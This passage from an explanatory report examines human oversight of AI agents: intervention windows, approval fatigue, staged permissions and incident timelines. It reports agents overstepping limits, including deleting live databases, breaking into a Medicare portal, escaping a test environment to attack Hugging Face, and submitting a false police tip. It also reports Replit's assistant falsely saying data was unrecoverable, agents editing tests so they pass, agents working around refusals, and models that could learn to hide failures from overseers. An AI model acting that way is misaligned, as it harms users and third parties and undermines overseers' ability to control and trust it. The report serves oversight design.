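Stopping reduces the number of completed jobs. If the lookup fails in four weeks of the year, the retailer has 48 completed runs and four messages instead of 52 completed runs, four of which deleted the wrong accounts. Stopping is an easy choice for a tidying job that can wait until Monday. It would be a harder choice for an agent that orders medicine or answers emergency calls, because doing nothing can cause harm.

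How testers score a stopped run affects which agent looks better. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts a run that a safety rule stops as a failure. Pan and colleagues say that an agent behaves reliably when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the matter to a person, and that testers should count this as a success. The retailer can avoid this disagreement by recording completed jobs and harmful actions separately, because with a single success score, an agent that guesses and is usually right could outrank one that stops.

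### Keeping the evidence current

Test results apply to the particular combination of model, prompt, tools and rules that was tested. Pan and colleagues say that whenever one of these changes, the organisation should document the change and retest the parts it affects. The retailer can *pin* versions, fixing the exact version of each component so that none changes until the retailer chooses to update it.

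Pinning a model's name isn't always enough, because Zhao and colleagues warn that a provider may change the model without changing the name. If that happened, the retailer would have a log of evidence about a model it no longer uses.

When the retailer makes a deliberate change, old logs can show part of its effect. Suppose it wants to add a rule that blocks risky actions, based on risk scores already in its logs. Zhao and colleagues replay each logged run until the new rule would first have made a difference. If it never would have, the old result still stands. If the rule would have ended the run, the retailer has to state how much it loses by stopping. If the rule would have refused the action and let the agent try something else, the log can't show what the agent would have done next.

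They tested two rules of this last kind on agents in an isolated command-line environment. They could not determine from a log of 7,200 runs whether to adopt either rule. They then restored saved copies of the environment and reran the agent only from the points where a rule blocked an action. This led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many agent calls.

It also matters whether the log records when harm occurred. Suppose a new rule would stop an agent before the third of four actions. The rule would prevent harm that came with the fourth action but not the second, so a log that records only that harm occurred can't show whether the rule would have prevented it. In the experiments, leaving out the timing raised the highest harm rate consistent with the evidence by up to 2.5 times.

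Customers and data change even if the retailer changes nothing. Pan and colleagues recommend watching the agent's inputs for unfamiliar data and its outputs for changes in how often it declines a task or how often people overrule it. They also list errors on fixed "sentinel" cases as a sign of drift.

Suppose the retailer runs 50 sentinel cases each week, and the agent's failure rate rises from 1% to 5%. An alarm that sounds at any failure has a 92% chance of detecting the change in the first week, but it would also give a false warning in about 39% of weeks before the change. An alarm that needs three failures would give a false warning about once in 72 weeks, but it would have a 46% chance of detecting the change in any given week, so detection would take about two weeks on average. The better threshold depends on how much damage the agent can do in those two weeks.

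### Widening permissions in stages

Instead of deciding once how much to trust an agent, an organisation can begin with close supervision and relax it as results accumulate. Utah does this with AI systems that renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce sets out three stages for the company Legion, whose system renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants:

| Stage | Physician's review | Agreement required |
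|---|---|---|
| First 250 requests | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Above 98% |
| Next 1,000 requests | Afterwards | Above 99% |
| Later requests | Monthly random samples | None stated |

Legion's system also has fixed limits at every stage. It can't issue new prescriptions, change doses or renew controlled substances. If it detects signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person, it must hand the case to a clinician.

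Another company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. According to Medical Economics (2026), physicians review its first 250 decisions in each class of drug, so good results with blood-pressure pills don't reduce the review of its decisions on asthma inhalers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires monthly reports on how often the system and physicians agree, requires written approval for changes to the company's plan, and lets the state end the pilot at any time. In October 2026, the state extended staged review to a system that writes first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

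The thresholds are fairly demanding but still allow errors. To pass Legion's second stage, the system can disagree with physicians at most nine times in 1,000. With nine disagreements, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 1.6%, or 160 in 10,000 renewals. Many of these disagreements would be harmless, but the system and the physician may also agree and both be wrong.

The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot because, it argued, every refill requires a clinical reassessment to adjust the dose and check for side effects, and patients might otherwise stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. High agreement between the system and the reviewing physicians would not address this objection if the physicians also made their decisions without reassessing the patient. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was still in its first phase,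 with a physician reviewing every refill. That was a reason not to suspend the pilot immediately, but it did not show whether the later phases would be safe.

The retailer could start by letting the agent only suggest merges. After several hundred correct suggestions, it could let the agent archive accounts and have an employee check them the next day. Later, the employee could check only a weekly sample. Rabanser and colleagues similarly propose requiring minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to normal use. They note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody reviews its work.

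### Actions that nobody can list in advance

Agents are useful because they can choose their own steps in a task, so nobody can list all their actions in advance. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that testing before release is not enough and that people need to supervise agents while they run. Fixed workflows remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. If the retailer prescribes all 40 steps, an ordinary program can do the task.

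Permissions limit what an agent can bring about, whatever method it uses. An agent with no means of deleting accounts can't delete them, whether it matches by name, postcode or some unforeseen method. Zhu and Cai similarly would widen an agent's scope only where there is evidence of bounded authority, failure detection and safe recovery. By that standard, a laboratory system that can run only approved procedures behind safety interlocks may deserve more trust than an office agent with unrestricted network access.

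This reply is strong when an organisation can name the harm and the agent can do its job without being able to cause it. It is weaker when the useful action is also the harmful one. An agent that removes duplicates needs permission to merge accounts, and the same permission lets it merge the wrong ones. The rule about customer numbers helps only if the numbers are correct. A cap of 50 merges per run limits the damage, but all 50 could be wrong.

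Someone also has to decide what the permissions should be. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why this is harder for agents than for ordinary software. An administrator can work out what access a conventional program needs because its function is known, but a language model can carry out many functions, and the access it needs changes with the request. Existing systems can enforce a policy on well-defined tools, but they don't solve the problem of writing one. Software might infer the policy from the user's instruction, but the retailer's instruction never defined a duplicate, so the software would have to guess, as the agent did.

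Some tools are so general that permission to use them barely limits what an agent can do. If the retailer lets the agent run any command on its server, the agent may be able to read, copy and delete the whole database. Replacing the command line with ten narrow tools would restore the limit, but the agent could no longer do tasks that those tools don't cover.

Permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how this happens when a company divides them among several agents. If one of the retailer's agents can read customer records and another can send e-mail, neither can leak the records alone, but the first might pass them to the second. The retailer would have to review both agents' permissions together to find that risk.

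## How speed shortens the time for a person to intervene

Even a well-restricted agent can do harm that a person has to stop. That person must act within the *intervention window*, the time between the first detectable sign of a problem and the moment when nobody can prevent or reverse its effect any more. The response has four parts: noticing that something may be wrong, understanding what it is, deciding what to do, and stopping the agent. It succeeds only if

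noticing + understanding + deciding + stopping < intervention window.

A faster agent leaves a person less time to intervene, but the time the person needs stays the same, because it depends on alarms, staffing and how hard the agent's work is to follow.

### Two minutes to save 600 accounts

In the duplicate-accounts run, the agent deletes 600 accounts at five a second, which takes 120 seconds. Suppose the database keeps no copies, and the first sign of trouble is the first deletion. An alert sounds after 20 seconds. The employee who handles alerts is busy for another 60 seconds, then needs 180 seconds to understand that the matching rule is wrong. Deciding to stop the run takes no extra time, because the employee has the authority to do so and the case is clear by then. Stopping the agent takes 10 seconds. The response takes 270 seconds in total, so it ends 150 seconds after the last deletion.

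By the time the alert sounds, 100 accounts are gone. By the time the employee starts to look, 400 are gone. Some changes to the response would help more than others:

| Change | Time from first deletion to stop | Accounts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270 seconds | 600 |
| No wait for the reviewer | 210 seconds | 600 |
| Instant alert and no wait | 190 seconds | 600 |
| Stop first, investigate afterwards | 90 seconds | 450 |
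| Alert 20 seconds after step 6 | 30 seconds | 150 |

Understanding the problem takes longer here than the deletions do, so even a better alarm and a more attentive employee would not save any accounts. If the employee stops the agent before investigating, 150 accounts are saved, but if most alerts are false, the employee will interrupt many good runs.

The last row assumes that each step before the deletions takes ten seconds. Steps 7 to 30 then take 240 seconds, so an employee who responds to the choice of rule at step 6 stops the agent 30 seconds into the deletions. An alarm at step 6 saves the most accounts but is the hardest change to make, because it would have to flag a choice that looks routine.

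The employee can still get the blame when responding takes longer than the window allows. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people who are held responsible for failures that others shaped. An employee who has a stop button but needs 270 seconds to respond in a 120-second window is in that position.

### Reacting and understanding

The 180 seconds allowed for understanding may be too short. Participants in the Magentic-UI study took longer than that to identify a wrong answer, even with the improved interface, and experts who diagnosed failures from logs took far longer. However, the retailer's employee needs only a good reason for suspicion to stop a run, not a full diagnosis.

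Research on automated driving shows that people can react quickly without understanding the situation. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, describes a simulator study of 79 people. Drivers who had been reading or watching videos put their hands back on the wheel as quickly as drivers who had been watching the road, but they then wandered 8 to 9 centimetres farther from the centre of the lane. TinyFish also cites a 2026 review of such research, in which people took two to three times as long to reach acceptable performance after taking over as the takeover itself had taken.

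These figures don't transfer directly to agents, because a driver knows what a road should look like, while an overseer may be seeing a database job for the first time. But a company that measures only how quickly its staff click "approve" or "stop" could underestimate how long they need to understand the situation, just as a driving study would if it timed only how quickly drivers put their hands back on the wheel.

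Better information at the handover can help a person understand the case faster. TinyFish describes a customer-support agent that passes a case to a person when the case falls outside its routines, when it can't retrieve the data it needs, or when it has low confidence in its reply. The person receives the full conversation, although TinyFish doesn't specify in its description whether this includes the agent's tool calls or any promises the agent has yet to keep. The agent hands over before it commits to anything, so the person has more time. The retailer's agent would hand over at step 6 only if it recognised that its rule was a guess.

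TinyFish recommends specifying the human reviewer as carefully as any other component of the system. The company should know how fast the reviewer can respond given their other work, how much they can take in before the time to intervene runs out, and what the agent does if nobody answers.

### Too many requests for the reviewers

Reviewers can also fall behind when every window is generous, simply because too many agents want their attention. Suppose a company runs 20 agents, each of which makes six requests an hour, and a request takes 90 seconds to review. The reviewers receive 120 requests an hour, which is

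120 × 90 seconds = 10,800 seconds = 3 hours of work.

Three reviewers could only just keep up if each handled 320 requests over an eight-hour day without pausing. This also assumes that they review the last request as carefully as the first, which approval fatigue makes unlikely.

Even three tireless reviewers would fall behind, because requests don't arrive evenly and the reviewers would have no spare time to clear the backlog after a busy few minutes. If requests arrive at random and review times are exponentially distributed with an average of 90 seconds, the queue for three reviewers grows without limit. Under the same assumptions, the standard queueing formula (Erlang C) gives an average wait of 46 seconds with four reviewers and 11 seconds with five.

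Extra reviewers fix this shortage of attention, but they don't necessarily fix a short window. If the retailer had enough staff to cut the wait from 60 seconds to 11, the response in the duplicate-accounts run would still take 221 seconds, and all 600 accounts would be gone. A longer window doesn't reduce the workload. If every harmful action took a day to become final, a single reviewer would still receive three hours of work every hour.

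Speed contributes to both problems. If the 20 agents worked twice as fast and asked for permission just as often per task, they would make 240 requests an hour and need six reviewers. Each reviewer would also have less time to prevent a mistake.

### How long agents work between human contacts

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the time horizon was about an hour. On METR's largely software tasks, it now doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

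The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how fast the agent works. An agent with a 27-hour horizon could finish a 27-hour task in one hour or in three days. The human times depend on who does the work. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it hires professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, and someone familiar with the project might be faster.

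A 27-hour horizon shows how much work can follow from a single instruction, but a company cannot safely leave an agent alone with a 27-hour task, since the agent fails at that length as often as it succeeds. A person would need more than three working days for such a task, and a manager could ask about it each morning. If an agent does the same work in an afternoon, it may make just as many decisions like the one at step 6 before anyone asks.

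In practice, many companies let their agents take far fewer steps on their own. TinyFish cites a field study of 86 agent systems in production, 68% of which ran for ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Under that limit, someone would check the retailer's run by step 10, after the agent had chosen its rule but well before the first deletion at step 31.

However, the number of steps is only a rough guide to risk. The retailer's agent can read records for 30 steps without harming anyone, while another agent may destroy a database in a single step.

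### What closed the window in real incidents

Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how speed, poor detection and slow reporting can each leave people too little time to intervene. They can't show how common each problem is, because cases where someone stopped the agent in time rarely make the news.

#### PocketOS: a deletion in nine seconds

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment. The company's founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the hosting provider, Railway. The same request removed the backups.

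Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were, because the latest backup available to PocketOS was three months old. (The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage, but Crane's 30 hours refer to the wait for an answer about recovery.)

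The deletion happened too fast for a person to intervene. Crane noticed the problem quickly, but a single request had already done the damage, so even someone watching every action would have seen the deletion only as it took effect.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Railway later recovered the data and now delays such deletions by 48 hours. But nobody could undo Saturday's disruption, and for more than a day Crane had no way to know whether there was still time to save the data.

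#### Replit: a false report that the data was lost

In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to make changes without permission. It then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and the restoration worked.

The deletion happened too quickly to prevent, but there was still time to reverse it. The greater danger was the assistant's false report, because a user who believed it might have given up while recovery was still possible.

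#### Medicare: 83 days before anyone told the agency

An internal OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

- *19 June 2026*: the agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. and retrieves public and non-public data.
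- *12 August*: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a retrospective review of billions of runs.
- *10 September*: OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address for security tips from the public.
- *11 September*: the agency's staff see the e-mail almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox.
- *15 September*: the agency confirms the vulnerability.

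The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the e-mail. The prime minister made the breach public on 24 September and said it had happened on 18 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The tabled documents date it a month earlier.

The agent's speed mattered little here. Nobody noticed the breach for weeks, so a much slower agent would have obtained the same data. Of the 83 days between the breach and the e-mail, poor detection accounts for at most 54 and slow reporting for at least 29. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. An earlier warning could not have undone the agent's reading of the non-public data, but it would have let the agency fix the vulnerability before someone else found it.

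The slow response inside the government fits a wider concern in *Regulating AI Agents*, which argues that mechanisms built for intermittent oversight don't equip regulators to intervene in what agents do. Checking an inbox once a day is adequate for many security tips, but if an agent were still active, the time to intervene could run out before anyone read the message.

#### Philadelphia: a false tip to the police

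In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Nobody could stop the form from arriving once the agent had sent it, but Anthropic could have prevented it from misleading an investigation by warning the police promptly. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. A slower agent would have made no difference, because the failures were slow detection and reporting.

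#### OpenAI and Hugging Face: warnings weeks before the intrusion

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates and times, in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents accessing the internet without permission |
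| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
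| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the active test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds. (TinyFish gives a period of 105 hours, which would mean one every 21 seconds.) At the faster rate, the agents would take another 15 actions while a reviewer spent three minutes trying to understand one.

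But OpenAI had a warning on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, when staff noticed the activity, traced it to the test and identified the message board. They decided to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another team had seen the board in use a month earlier. When responders dealt with the compromised service on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or realise how significant the agents' communication was.

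Stopping that run on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to runs OpenAI launched from 7 July, and they got out through a different vulnerability. To prevent it, OpenAI would probably have had to suspend this whole group of tests until it understood why agents kept communicating and leaving their environment. Its report acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

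Detection also failed during the intrusion. Hugging Face discovered and disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The alert on 19 July came six days after the intrusion ended and concerned different activity, inside OpenAI's own systems.

The volume of evidence was a further obstacle. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. One person glancing at each item for ten seconds would need more than 194 hours. The investigators also had more than a thousand very long transcripts to study, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe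 as often unreliable.

METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's detection or response, so the dates of the alerts and decisions rest on OpenAI's account. By that account, on 19 July staff took about five and a half hours after the alert to stop the first runs. Staff were investigating during that time, but the agents moved faster, gaining control of more of OpenAI's research systems and creating a new administrator account.

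## Human approval and why it weakens with use

An approval gate makes the agent wait for permission, so the person doesn't have to keep up with it. If the retailer's agent can't delete anything until the employee answers, the employee can take as long as necessary to work out whether the matching rule is sound. But a gate prevents a mistake only if the employee recognises it. That depends on what the request shows and on whether the employee is still reading requests closely when one contains a mistake.

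### What each kind of approval shows

The employee could approve the agent's plan before the run begins, approve each action separately, approve a finished batch of changes before they take effect, or watch the run live with the power to interrupt it.

| Form of oversight | What the employee sees | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | The intended steps, perhaps including the matching rule | A wrong value in one deletion command; any departure from the plan |
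| Approving each action | One command at a time | The rule behind the command; harm that several actions cause together |
| Approving a finished batch | All 600 proposed deletions, side by side | Duplicates the agent missed; anything that took effect earlier in the run |
| Watching live | Messages and tool calls as they appear | Whatever passes too quickly or looks routine |

A bad rule is easiest to catch in the plan, before the agent has acted on it. An employee can object to "match accounts by e-mail address, keep the most recently used one, delete the rest", but "find the duplicates and remove them" doesn't specify a rule to object to. Neither plan would reveal that the agent later types account number 10482 into a deletion command instead of 10428, because that command doesn't exist yet when the employee approves the plan. Friedrichsen's *AI and the ironies of automation* describes a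 further problem with long plans. They run from 50 to several hundred lines, are written with complete conviction and are usually correct, and the reader misses a rare error deep in the text.

If the employee had to approve each action, they would see the number 10482, but only as one of 600 requests. Reviewing them all at ten seconds each would take 100 minutes. The employee also couldn't tell from the number alone whether the account is a duplicate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. For example, exporting customer records may look harmless until a later action e-mails the file to a supplier.

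Even programmers cannot always tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, 31 of which involved approval prompts that contained too little information. The prompts showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

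Refusing an action may not prevent its outcome either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents look for a workaround after a refusal. An employee who refuses to let an agent delete an account might next be asked to approve blanking out the account's details, and would have to recognise that the effect is the same.

When the employee reviews a finished batch, the agent prepares all 600 deletions and shows each account next to the one it would keep. Account 10482 now stands out because the two names don't match. The employee may also notice that dozens of the pairs are couples, which they couldn't see from a single request. But the list doesn't include duplicates the agent missed, and some actions can't wait for the batch. If the agent e-mailed customers along the way, those messages went out before the review.

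Watching live would be hopeless during the deletions, which happen at five a second. It is more likely to work earlier, while the agent is still grouping accounts by e-mail address. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on agents that operate ordinary screens, in which overseeing the agent helped people avoid manipulative interfaces but also fixed their attention on one part of the display and added to their mental load. Interrupting an agent can also be difficult. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent in the middle of a run didn't get it back on track, so he or she had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Starting again is much harder when the agent has already deleted half the accounts in a database than when it is only writing a draft.

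### Bainbridge's irony

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before language models existed. They identified the hazard of automation bias, which Article 14 also mentions. An employee with this bias notices that the names in a pair differ but assumes the agent had a reason. Another hazard is losing *situation awareness*, which is a person's perception and understanding of the relevant facts around them. An employee who has lost it may not know which rule the agent chose, or that the deletions have started.

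*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, explained why automation tends to produce supervisors in this condition. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, including rescuing the system when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring may have become a beginner again. The operator takes over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

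The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

People can't make up for this by watching harder. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display that barely changes. Plants sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" is an even weaker check. And if a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because they can't verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge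 whether they seem acceptable.

Better automation makes the human's part harder because it removes practice and leaves the difficult cases. The same is true of approval gates. Suppose a reviewer handles 320 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, so a harmful request arrives about every three working days. If the agent improves until only one in 10,000 is harmful, the gap grows to about 31 working days, and a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99.99% of the time. With each uneventful week, the reviewer learns to see reading the requests as a waste of effort.

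Part of Bainbridge's argument does not apply to agents. A pilot has to keep the aircraft flying while working out what is wrong, whereas an employee can often leave the agent waiting. Bainbridge recommended stopping automatically where stopping is simple and inexpensive. The overseer of an agent may therefore not need to react quickly, but still needs to be able to recognize a duplicate account.

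### Approval fatigue in the data

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention from answering many permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of it. The company hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command (approving it did nothing dangerous). Testers caught the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

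About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts, which is perhaps more worrying than the steep decline with more prompts. Tiredness therefore explains only part of the failure. The testers were working in an environment set up for the study and had nothing to lose, which probably made them more careless than an engineer at work. Testers who click fast may also get through more prompts, in which case some of the decline reflects who they were and not how tired they had become. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with automated review.

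The same article reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently still object when a request is infrequent and substantial. However, a plan contains more to disagree with than a command to list some files, so attention doesn't explain the whole gap.

People also approve bad actions when they have seen few requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve each action individually let through about 40% of those seven. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire people out, but some participants may have thought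 the extra actions looked helpful.

Many users respond to constant prompts by switching them off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or hurry rather than growing trust. A vendor that widens an agent's permissions because the user has approved the same action 20 times may therefore be wrong to infer trust.

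### How 17 developers oversee their agents

Most experiments on oversight give people artificial tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues instead interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, for about an hour each, on how they oversee the coding agents they use at work. They sorted the answers into four forms of oversight work:

- *A priori control* means setting limits before giving the agent a task, for instance by listing what it may never delete.
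- *Co-planning* means drafting a plan with the agent and cutting the job into small pieces. One developer sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code personally to show the agent what was wanted.
- *Real-time monitoring* means following the agent's actions and reasoning as it works, and stepping in when necessary.
- *Post hoc review* means checking and correcting the result.

The developers rarely monitored agents live. The researchers suspect this is because small tasks finish quickly, so a glance at the end seems enough. When developers did notice trouble during a run, they often noticed it from an indirect sign, such as an unusually long running time.

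The developers talked most about post hoc review, which they found hard. Reading code that an agent has written takes longer than reading your own. One developer spent quite a while working out where to change a font size. If a developer asks for a correction, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to start the review again. The developers had adopted four shortcuts in response.

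Developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did. They also took passed tests as proof that the code was correct, since test results are much quicker to read than code, and skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. They trusted the agent most in areas they knew least about. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when both produced similar answers.

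All of these shortcuts can fail. An agent can depart from its plan, and agents in *ImpossibleBench* passed tests by editing them. Two agents may share a misconception. Skimming a list of 600 deletions would probably not reveal two swapped digits. Dhanorkar and colleagues nevertheless regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody has time to examine everything an agent produces. Some developers also varied their scrutiny sensibly. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations.

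The sample is narrow. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most participants were at well-resourced companies where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. Their tasks were small, so the study provides little evidence about supervising an agent through a run of several hours. Interviews also can't establish how many errors developers missed by using each shortcut. The researchers expect less experienced users to struggle more, which is plausible, but they didn't interview any.

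### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues argue that human approval becomes less reliable over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who uses an agent has to do their own work and also check the agent's, and much of that checking is repetitive approval. The repetition encourages quick, automatic judgement, and people don't easily switch to slow, deliberate thinking in the middle of a task. The agent also does the work that used to keep their expertise fresh, and beginners may never acquire that expertise at all.

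They also describe a feedback loop through training. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and judge deployed agents by signals such as task completion and how often users disapprove. Suppose the retailer's employee is tired and approves any plan that sounds fluent. If the developer counts these approvals as successes, training will favour plans that are short, confident and easy to skim, because tired people approve those. The next version might write "remove 600 duplicate accounts" and leave out the e-mail rule, and the employee would approve that even faster. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stops being a good measure of whether the action was right. In a worse case, a model could learn which failures people tend to catch and hide its problems from them.

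The evidence supports some links in this chain better than others. In Anthropic's experiment, attention fell within a session, but a night's sleep may restore it. For lasting loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on studies of other kinds of work, including an observational study of endoscopists who had begun to use AI in colonoscopies and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. Writing an essay with a language model is quite different from supervising an agent. Their closest evidence on agents is the interview study of developers, which shares an author with their paper and took place at a single point in time. They call the feedback loop "potential" and cite no case where anyone has observed all of it.

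That is still enough reason to check for it. A developer that trains on user approvals could compare a sample of them with independent reviews of the same actions. If users approved a growing share of actions but the reviewers did not, the model would be learning to win approval without doing the job better.

### Remedies, and which of them anyone has tested

*Fewer and better-chosen requests.* Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce and would reserve it for decisions that need judgement. It may be possible to cut many requests. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of the tool calls in a sample of nearly a million appeared to be irreversible. If that held for the retailer, asking only about irreversible actions would reduce 1,000 requests to eight. A Claude model classified the calls from limited context, so the true share could be higher.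 *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

Yan tested a way to ask people for approval less often. A second group of participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked about every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves, and they explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The experiment shows that fewer prompts don't by themselves make people answer more carefully, but it can't isolate why this group did worse,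 because the groups' interfaces differed in several ways.

*Recording a view first.* The reviewer writes down their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that the agent's answer can't anchor theirs. The retailer's employee might define a duplicate as "same person, same date of birth" and then find that the agent's plan uses e-mail addresses, a conflict that would be hard to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which similar measures reduced overreliance on AI advice, although there are signs that people like such systems less. A 2026 experiment tried related measures on plans for AI-assisted writing. Neither experiment involved someone supervising an agent through a long run. The method would be impractical for 600 separate deletions, but it suits a single plan well.

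*Planted errors* are known mistakes that an organisation puts into an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of threats into X-rays of ordinary bags. Researchers have studied the method there for at least two decades, and Anthropic's experiment with a swapped prompt used the same kind of test with agents. There is therefore good reason to think that planted errors can measure attention, but it is less clear whether they improve it. Mitchell and colleagues propose using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

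Bainbridge objected to a similar idea, warning that if managers artificially raise the failure rate, operators will stop trusting the system. Telling staff that some errors are planted, and keeping them rare, might prevent this loss of trust, but rare tests provide little information. A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors could still miss up to 14% of such errors, by the same 95% bound that applies to an agent's clean test runs. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots every absurd command may still accept a plausible but wrong matching rule.

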